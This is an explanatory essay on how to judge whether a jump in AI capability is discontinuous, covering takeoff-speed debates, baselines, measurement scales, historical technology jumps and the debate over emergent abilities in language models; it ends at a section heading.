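# When a jump in AI capability counts as discontinuous: baselines, scales and tests

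## What a claim of discontinuity compares

Companies release new AI models every few weeks, and researchers test them on mathematics, programming and other skills. Most releases raise the best known score slightly or not at all. Occasionally one raises it a great deal, and people argue over whether progress was discontinuous, meaning that AI capability jumped instead of continuing along its earlier path. They often agree on the scores but disagree because they compare the new model with different things, such as the pace of progress in previous years, the computing power that went into the model, or what forecasters had expected.

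The argument belongs to an older dispute about takeoff, the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from a project that studies the history of technology, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of takeoffs by duration: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, minutes to days for a fast one. Gradualists expect moderately powerful AI to transform the economy well before extremely powerful AI exists. Their opponents think that a system may have most of the ingredients of a far stronger one and still have little effect on the world, so that the decisive step comes with hardly any warning. Much depends on who is right, since gradual progress would let people meet dangerous behaviour first in weaker systems and would give governments time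 to react. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.)

Takeoff is hard to define by its duration without agreement on when it begins. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion that statisticians could check: takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. The same should hold at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would include several years of extraordinary growth before output doubled in a single year. AI Impacts searched estimates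 of past world output for doublings that broke this pattern and found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, the older of them in a period with sparse records. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore break with the last five thousand years of economic growth. Christiano still gives it a probability of about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff.

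A takeoff that is slow in this sense can still be abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can fully replace human labour and AI output triples every year. Let human output be one unit. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from one unit to three, which takes the total from two to four. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 of a unit to one unit, which almost doubled the total, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, although AI output went from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

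### Four choices behind every verdict

Mathematics has an exact definition of discontinuity, but no record of AI progress can show that it is met. A quantity jumps at a moment t if the value it approaches from earlier dates differs from the value it approaches from later ones. Checking this requires values at dates arbitrarily close to t, whereas AI scores are recorded at a finite number of dates, days or months apart. Straight lines between successive scores give a continuous curve, but a step function that stays flat between scores and jumps at each new one fits the same points equally well. More frequent measurement shortens the gaps without closing them, so even if two scores a week apart differ by 20 points, a steep continuous curve can still join them.

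When people call a jump in AI capability discontinuous, they mean that it was much larger than some reasonable expectation. A sudden rise is not enough, because the best publicly available score always stays flat between releases and rises on the day of a release. By that standard every new record would count as a discontinuity, even a gain of a tenth of a point. To judge whether a jump was large enough, someone has to choose a measure, a scale, a baseline and a threshold.

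The measure is the quantity on the vertical axis, and whether a jump counts as discontinuous can depend on which measure is chosen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technologies, found that nuclear weapons represented about seven thousand years of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive. It found no clear progress in explosive energy per dollar, though the evidence on that measure is weak.

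The choice of scale determines which gains count as equal. If a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8, its steps grow in ordinary units but are equal on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is the same length. Choosing a scale is unusually difficult for AI. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that anyone who calls a model a big leap needs a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. He thinks AI capability has no such scale, because test scores can rank two models without establishing how much better one is. If Lewis is right, every statement about the size of a jump depends partly on convention, and the best analysts can do is state their convention and try others.

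The baseline is the score one would have expected without the advance. Analysts can estimate it by extending the prior rate, which is the average progress per year before the advance. They can also use a compute-scaled trend, a curve fitted to other models that predicts a score from the amount of computation behind a model, or they can use what forecasters expected. These baselines can differ. A model may score above the extended prior rate but exactly where the compute-scaled trend predicts, and forecasters who knew about its computing power may not have been surprised.

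The threshold is how far an advance must exceed the baseline to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts measures this excess by how many years early the advance arrived, and sets thresholds at ten and a hundred years. These thresholds suit centuries of data on ships and bridges better than a few years of AI scores.

Christiano's criterion uses world output as its measure, doublings as its scale, the economy's own earlier growth as its baseline, and a factor of four between doubling times as its threshold. World output is a weak measure of AI progress because regulation and slow adoption can hold it near its old path while the best systems' capabilities jump. Nor can anyone apply the criterion in full until the economy is already doubling at unprecedented speed. Disputes about particular models therefore rely on measures of the models themselves.

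### How researchers measure AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then score near the maximum, and further improvement no longer shows in the scores.

Analysts usually track progress by plotting the frontier series, the best score any model had reached by each date. A model enters the series only if it beats every earlier release. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had held the record on the group's main index since June, with 162.5 points. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 about six weeks after Fable 5, but it scored 161.6, so the series did not change. Weaker or cheaper models can also improve a great deal without changing the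 series.

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, so that comparisons can outlast any one of them. The method comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams still need a common scale. As Epoch AI sets it out, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

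A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the whole table of results, so one model's ECI can shift a little when results for other models are added. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which also uses benchmarks that are not public.

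METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

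Time horizons, too, can be measured reliably only up to a limit. In May 2026 METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's evidence on public models and concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

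Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations. More training compute generally yields a better model, so it can serve as a baseline. Better algorithms get the same result with less compute. A report on takeoff speeds by the foundation Open Philanthropy therefore uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms.

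Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, before developers train it further for particular uses. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If p is typically one in ten, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3; if p is typically one in five, the loss is about 1.6. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss equals log-perplexity. A lower loss usually goes with better performance on tasks, but a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed improvement in performance.

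### Level jumps and slope changes

A score can leave its trend in two ways. In a level jump it rises above the trend once, and progress then continues at the old rate, so that the new line runs parallel to the old one. In a slope change, which many writers call a trend break, the rate of progress itself changes and stays changed. Suppose that up to a date τ the score follows the line a + bt. From then on it follows

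y(t) = a + bt + J + c(t − τ),

where J is the level jump and c the change in slope. If c is zero, the lead over the old trend stays at J for good. If c is positive, the lead grows every year, and forecasts from the old trend get steadily worse. A small slope change can thus matter more in the end than a spectacular jump.

On the day of a release, nobody can tell a one-time jump from a change in the growth rate, because a single score above the old trend gives one equation with two unknowns, J and c. Separating them requires scores from later models. A jump and faster growth can also occur together. The Fairey Delta 2's 1956 airspeed record was well above the earlier trend, and AI Impacts found that average growth in the record then went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year.

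Something similar happened in AI with reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI introduced them in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times faster than that of other models on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. The fourth measure, an index built on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

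Epoch AI's figures of September 2026 show J and c separately. The ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for the others was at about 132.6, a gap of under 5 points. By the end of February 2025 the gap was more than 8 points. The initial jump is the less certain part of this result, because Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the next model on each line overlapped in September 2024, and a single model could have belonged to either line.

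In November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it was an open question whether AI progress had shown a level jump or a slope change. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR put the current rate of capability progress at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models could see a level jump, with a step change at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and that a slope change remains. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

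### A worked example: the data

To make the baselines easier to compare, suppose the best AI models had the following scores on an invented index at the start of each year. The compute column gives the record-holding model's training compute as a multiple of the 2023 figure.

| Start of year | Best score on the index | Training compute (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 1 |
| 2024 | 110 | 10 |
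| 2025 | 120 | 100 |
| 2026 | 145 | 10,000 |

Compute rose tenfold in each of the first two years and a hundredfold in the third. The median forecast for the 2026 score was 132, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Whether the actual score of 145 counts as discontinuous depends on whether it is compared with the prior rate, the compute-scaled trend or the forecasts.

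## Counting a jump in years of earlier progress

The prior rate is the easiest of the three baselines to apply, because it requires nothing beyond the record itself. The fullest account of how to use it is AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers work out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the new gain, then subtract the years that actually passed:

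size in years = (new score − last score) ÷ prior rate − years elapsed.

Their example is a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the development came 95 years early.

If the earlier trend was exponential, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the scores, and the prior rate is the average yearly rise in the logarithm. Suppose the 600 units had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at that level. Steady percentage growth adds more units every year, so the jump to 800 equals about 81 years of earlier progress.

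AI Impacts calculates the prior rate of progress as the average between the first and last points in a chosen stretch of the data, rather than by fitting a line to all the points. A line between those two points passes exactly through the latest record before the jump, so the result is easy to interpret as the extra time the old trend would have needed to reach the new score. However, one odd score at either end can distort the rate. The stretch can start after the oldest record, so if a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the researchers may judge a record from 1992 only by progress since 1967. They assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly show something else, and they do not measure a jump with fewer than two earlier points.

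A jump equal to ten to a hundred years of earlier progress counts as moderate, and one of more than a hundred years counts as large. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new score falls outside any plausible continuation of it. A large jump may not be robust if the earlier record is sparse or irregular.

In the worked example, the index rose from 100 to 120 in two years, a prior rate of 10 points a year. It then gained 25 points in one year:

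25 ÷ 10 − 1 = 1.5 years.

The old trend would have reached 145 in the middle of 2027, but the model reached it at the start of 2026, about a year and a half earlier. AI Impacts would not list this jump as a discontinuity. The model would have had to score 230 for the jump to count as a moderate one.

A single fast step may be a level jump or the start of a slope change. AI Impacts assumes that progress has become much faster only after two jumps in a row, and then starts a new trend at the third point. Suppose the index keeps rising by 25 points a year, to 170 in 2027 and 195 in 2028. The prior rate for 2027 is 15 points a year, the average from 2023 to 2026, so the 2027 score is two-thirds of a year early. For 2028, AI Impacts would use the new rate of 25 points a year and find no jump. A lasting acceleration therefore stops counting as a jump after two steps, even though progress is still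 two and a half times as fast as it was before 2025.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 technological trends, though the project's main page gives the number as 38. Ten events each produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
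|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
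| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events were smaller or less robust. Five clearly departed from the trend, by ten to a hundred years of progress. The other 48 also beat the best guess at the trend by at least ten years, sometimes by over a century, but the earlier data were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

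AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but accounted on average for 14% of a trend's total progress.

These figures probably overstate how often technology jumps in general, because AI Impacts went looking for abrupt progress. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs, and offered between $50 and $500 for strong cases, as Discover reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. From about ninety suggestions, the researchers picked those that looked promising and for which they could find data. They describe the result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. A rough check by Nuño Sempere found a lower rate. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies that he considered roughly random and found big discontinuities in between 4 and 12 of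 them (8% to 24%), compared with AI Impacts' 12 trends in 38 (32%).

AI Impacts also found that jumps of ten years or more were more common in measures of a product's features than in measures closer to its purpose. Features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 of these jumps per trend. Measures closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day, averaged 0.3, though there were only six such measures. If the same is true of AI, scores on a narrow skill should jump more often than measures of how well a model does the work people want from it.

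Many of the jumps also came with a change in the rate of progress. In 1986 a new material raised the highest known superconducting temperature to a level 26 years ahead of trend, and YBa2Cu3O7 followed a year later. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and went on to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year. According to Grace, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a large jump in AI scores would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

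### Chess, Go and the effect of hardware

Chess programs have a long and fairly regular record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates them by playing them against one another on standard hardware, using the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead should win about three-quarters of the time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) found no jump of ten years or more in the top rating between 1984 and 2018, though a four-year jump in 2008 stood out. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) dated what seems to be the same jump to 2007 and put it at a bit over five years. The subtraction in the formula may explain the difference in size, since a gain worth five years of progress is only four years early if it took a year to arrive.

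Part of that jump came from faster test hardware. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz machine to a 2.4 GHz one at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed huge jumps at about that time, but theirs were roughly 120 points smaller. So the new machine probably accounts for about 120 points of the jump, and better software for the rest.

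Hardware matters to such a count even when nobody changes the test. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and ten times the computing power went with 242 more points. Programs used 38% more computing power each year, which at that exchange rate is worth about 34 points. Most of the prior rate in chess, then, is the rate at which programmers added hardware. Someone who ran a program on ten times the computing power behind the last record, one year later, could expect to land

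242 ÷ 37.6 − 1 = 5.4 years

ahead of trend without a single new idea. Software improved over the same decades, so the figure of 242 may include some of its effect. But the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, used a similar figure of 200 points when it planned its hardware, and that would still put the program more than four years ahead.

The same problem affects the dispute over Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games, and the president of the British Go Association called this a "large, sudden jump in strength". People at DeepMind and elsewhere said experts had not expected such a result for another decade or more. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, examined the claim a few months later in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) and concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps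 a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance. One forecaster had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only about a year off. Progress slowed after that forecast, so a trend that started later would have put AlphaGo further ahead of schedule.

Much of AlphaGo's lead disappears after adjusting for hardware. Its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program on record. Its smallest version used 48 CPUs and one GPU, and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. The extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which is the difference between a human amateur and a professional. Brundage thought AlphaGo probably still improved on earlier programs when run on equal hardware, but could not tell by how much.

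No one seems to have converted the jump in Go into a reliable number of years. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* reports that AI Impacts once listed Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to investigate, but the project's completed studies do not include it. Playing strength is hard to compare over time because early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, as Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Even a chart of later results, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, relies on assumptions to put amateurs and professionals on one scale, for instance that a professional grade is worth a third of a handicap stone.

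Progress on Atari video games in 2017 can be measured with or without extra hardware. At the end of 2016, the best system had a median score of about 150% across some fifty games, where 100% is the level of a professional games tester. In 2017, a system called Ape-X reached 434%, a gain of 284 percentage points, but it used far more computing power and practice than its predecessors. The best result Brundage found for his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) among systems with resources comparable to those predecessors was 223%, a gain of 73 points. The larger gain shows what the field could do by the end of 2017, while the smaller one comes closer to showing how much its methods had improved.

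### Weaknesses of the count

Dividing by the prior rate makes the result very sensitive to slow periods. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of trend among the tallest structures ever built, because nobody had built anything much taller than the Egyptian pyramids for more than four thousand years. Among the tallest freestanding structures that existed at the time, it was 54 years ahead. If the prior rate is zero, any progress equals infinitely many years, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside. The prior rate on an AI benchmark can be close to zero. Suppose the best score on a new test rises from 0% to 1% in two years and then reaches 31% a year later. The formula gives 30 ÷ 0.5 − 1, or 59 years, even though the test is only three years old.

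Delayed progress has the opposite effect, which AI Impacts chose deliberately. Suppose a record that had been rising by 2 units a year stands still for fifty years and then rises by 100 units at once. People at the time would call that sudden, but the size of the jump is 100 ÷ 2 − 50 = 0 years, because the technology has only returned to its old path. This measure is reasonable for finding progress that came earlier than the long-run trend implied. It is less helpful for judging whether the world will have time to react.

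The exclusion is also fragile, because it works only if the record doesn't move at all. In the worked example, if a company had released a model with a score of 121 one month before the model that scored 145, the index would have gained only 21 points in the first 35 months, and the prior rate would fall to 7.2 points a year. The jump would be 24 points, and only a month would have passed since the last record, so the result would be 3.25 years instead of 1.5. A trivial improvement just before a big one can thus more than double the measured jump, and AI companies release models often enough for this to matter.

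Researchers also have to use their judgement twice, once to choose the earlier trend and once to decide whether a jump is robust. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of trend if one expects ship size to grow exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola, and by that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Sempere instead counted forwards to the next longer ship, which appeared in 1899 and makes the *Great Eastern* about 40 years early. Land speed records contain no ten-year jumps against a single straight line, but four if one divides the record into several lines. The scale matters too. Sempere puts the first flight around the world to beat ships and trains 11 years ahead when measured in days of travel, and 40.5 years ahead on a logarithmic scale. Labelling a jump robust helps with noisy data, but researchers still have to choose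 the earlier trend before they can judge a departure from it.

The ten-year threshold is the most obvious problem for AI. AI Impacts applied it to AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and found no discontinuity. The only earlier results were from 2010 and 2011, so the record covered a single year of progress. To be ten years ahead of the trend in 2012, AlexNet would have needed a gain eleven times as large as all the progress on record, which may be impossible on a test with a maximum score. Time horizons have no maximum, but the threshold is hardly more realistic for them. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. To meet the threshold, a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed immediately by one that could do tasks of about 145,000 hours, or roughly seventy years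 of full-time work.

No shorter threshold is obviously right, so it makes more sense to report the number of years together with the length of the record used to calculate the prior rate. The 1.5-year jump in the worked example seems small compared with the telegraph cable's, but it equals three-quarters of the two years of data used to calculate that rate. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. That is far too small a jump for AI Impacts to list, but seven months was long enough for METR's time horizon to double.

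## How the scale of measurement changes the size of a jump

In the worked example, the 2026 model is 1.5 years ahead of trend when one counts in index points. Suppose that every 10 points stand for a doubling in the length of task the best model can complete, and that this length was one hour in 2023. The series then becomes 1, 2, 4 and 22.6 hours. Task length rose by 3 hours in the first two years, a prior rate of 1.5 hours a year, and then by 18.6 hours in one year:

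18.6 ÷ 1.5 − 1 = 11.4 years.

This exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The same four models show no discontinuity when measured in index points, which measure doublings, but a moderate one when measured in hours.

Part of the 11.4 years would have appeared without any jump. If the old doubling had continued, the 2026 model would have reached 8 hours, and measuring in hours would still have put it 4 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or 1.7, years ahead of trend. A quantity that doubles every year rises above a straight line drawn through its past values, and the apparent lead grows with the length of the record. After eleven years of regular doubling, the next doubling would appear ten years ahead of trend. AI Impacts allows for exponential trends, but three early points are rarely enough to identify one. Here, a straight line from 1 hour to 4 hours passes through 2.5 hours in 2024, only half an hour above the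 actual figure.

### Logarithmic and linear axes

Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on a log axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, and as a steepening curve on a linear axis. On a log axis, a rise from 4 to 22.6 minutes is as tall as a rise from 4 to 22.6 hours, although the second adds sixty times as much working time. A linear axis puts everything before 2026 in the lowest fifth of the graph, so progress seems to begin with the latest model. If task length kept doubling every year until 2032, however, the 2026 jump would take up little more than 1% of the linear graph's height.

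Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes on METR's measure, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Lewis points out that if capability is measured in minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the step is about 1.3, or nine months of progress at the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025. Lewis grants that the example is a little unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and horizons of that length are very uncertain. On METR's 80% horizon, the step in minutes is only about 40% as large as everything before it.

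Researchers usually choose the scale by convention. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before it fits any trend, so the acceleration it found means that the horizon began doubling faster. Measured in hours, the horizon would have accelerated even with a constant doubling time.

Many graphs of AI progress have log axes, and there is some evidence on how the public reads them. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an April 2020 experiment that showed about 2,000 US residents the country's COVID-19 death toll, half on a linear axis and half on a log axis. Participants were then asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. In the linear group, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the log group. With an invented disease, which ruled out prior knowledge, the figures were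 about 92% and 10%.

The participants also predicted the toll a week ahead, and it actually rose from 39,014 to 54,256. According to the team's article for general readers, *People Do Not Understand Logarithmic Graphs Used to Visualize COVID-19* (2020), the average guess was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the log group, and both groups were about equally confident. The log group's average was too high by more, so the log graph did not simply make the epidemic look slower than it was.

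Romano and colleagues also report that the axis changed people's views on closing businesses and wearing masks. This result is weaker because the two groups' policy views did not clearly differ until the researchers adjusted for other answers. One of those answers was how well each person had understood the graph, which itself depended on the axis. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect among Canadians.

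Log graphs are better than linear ones for some purposes. Participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found it easier to predict growth of around 31% per step on a log axis, where they only had to continue a straight line. Romano's question, by contrast, was about the number of deaths, which a linear axis shows directly. On this evidence, a log axis suits the question of whether AI's growth rate has changed, but many readers who see one will misjudge how much more the latest model can do.

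### Tests with a pass mark

A log axis changes the size of a jump, whereas a pass mark can create a jump even when the underlying progress is steady. In an example from Scott Alexander, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, an AI starts at IQ 100 and gains one point a year, and the benchmark measures the share of tasks requiring IQ 120 that it can do. Its score stays at 0% for twenty years and then goes to 100%. AI Impacts' formula puts the AI zero years ahead of trend in IQ points, but gives no answer for benchmark scores because the prior rate of progress is zero.

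Most benchmarks are less extreme because their tasks vary in difficulty. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a thousand questions of about equal difficulty separate models very finely, but only within a narrow range of ability. If the difficulty varies widely, the same number of questions covers a wide range, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level. The slope α in the ECI equation expresses this difference. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At the recent frontier rate of 14 points a year, that is eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

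### Schaeffer and colleagues on emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about pass marks a few years earlier, in the debate over emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They compared models by size instead of date, but the measurement scale raises the same problem.

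Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that many of these abilities came from the scoring. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text; in arithmetic one can think of them as digits. Suppose that a larger model is steadily more likely to get each digit right, and call that chance p. If the answer has L digits and errors are independent, then

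chance that the whole answer is right = p^L,

average number of wrong digits = L(1 − p).

For five-digit answers this gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Each row has, on average, half a wrong digit fewer than the row before. The first step adds 5 percentage points to the share of correct answers, and the last adds 41. Small tests make this contrast sharper. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a hundred-question test and look wholly incapable.

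Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if it was entirely right, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The improvement became smooth when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the original score.

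"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, because most of the other models with reported emergent abilities were not available to run. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, both of which give full marks or none. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

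The researchers also deliberately produced emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. In one family of small networks that compressed and reconstructed images, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

The evidence that metrics can create jumps is strong, because Schaeffer and colleagues held the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring. The result does not show that metrics caused every reported jump, and they say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities. Their direct test covered two arithmetic tasks and four models.

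### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Other scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the paper had not fully refuted the idea of emergence, and several later experiments support them. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models through training and plotted their scores on two multiple-choice exams against pretraining loss. Scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This is a change in slope rather than a jump in level, but it appeared with accuracy and with two smoother measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score.

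*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. On an addition task, the models fell into two groups, one much better than the other. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on whichever token the model predicted worst. Using a continuous measure rules out a pass mark as the cause, but not stretching, since p^L is also continuous and still turns small differences into large ones. Several unrelated measures changing together would be better evidence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports this for word length, vocabulary and other features of a small model's text during training.

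By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. They still do not know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests checking whether a jump persists under other metrics, under other prompts, and when easy and hard questions are analysed separately.

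Another reply is that the jump does come from the pass mark but still matters. A program that fails because of one wrong character is useless to someone who can't repair it, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing measure itself, which may be impossible to predict from the smooth one. It also suggests that hindsight bias may play a part, since researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after the natural one has jumped. Mowshowitz makes a similar point with a driver who keeps adding fuel to make a car go faster until the engine explodes. The fuel level rose continuously, but that hardly helps the driver.

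Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. The smooth measure is better evidence of whether the models themselves changed abruptly. The pass mark may be the right measure for someone who has to prepare for what the models can do, provided that it reflects what the task requires rather than a choice made by the test's author.

### Why capability indices have no natural unit

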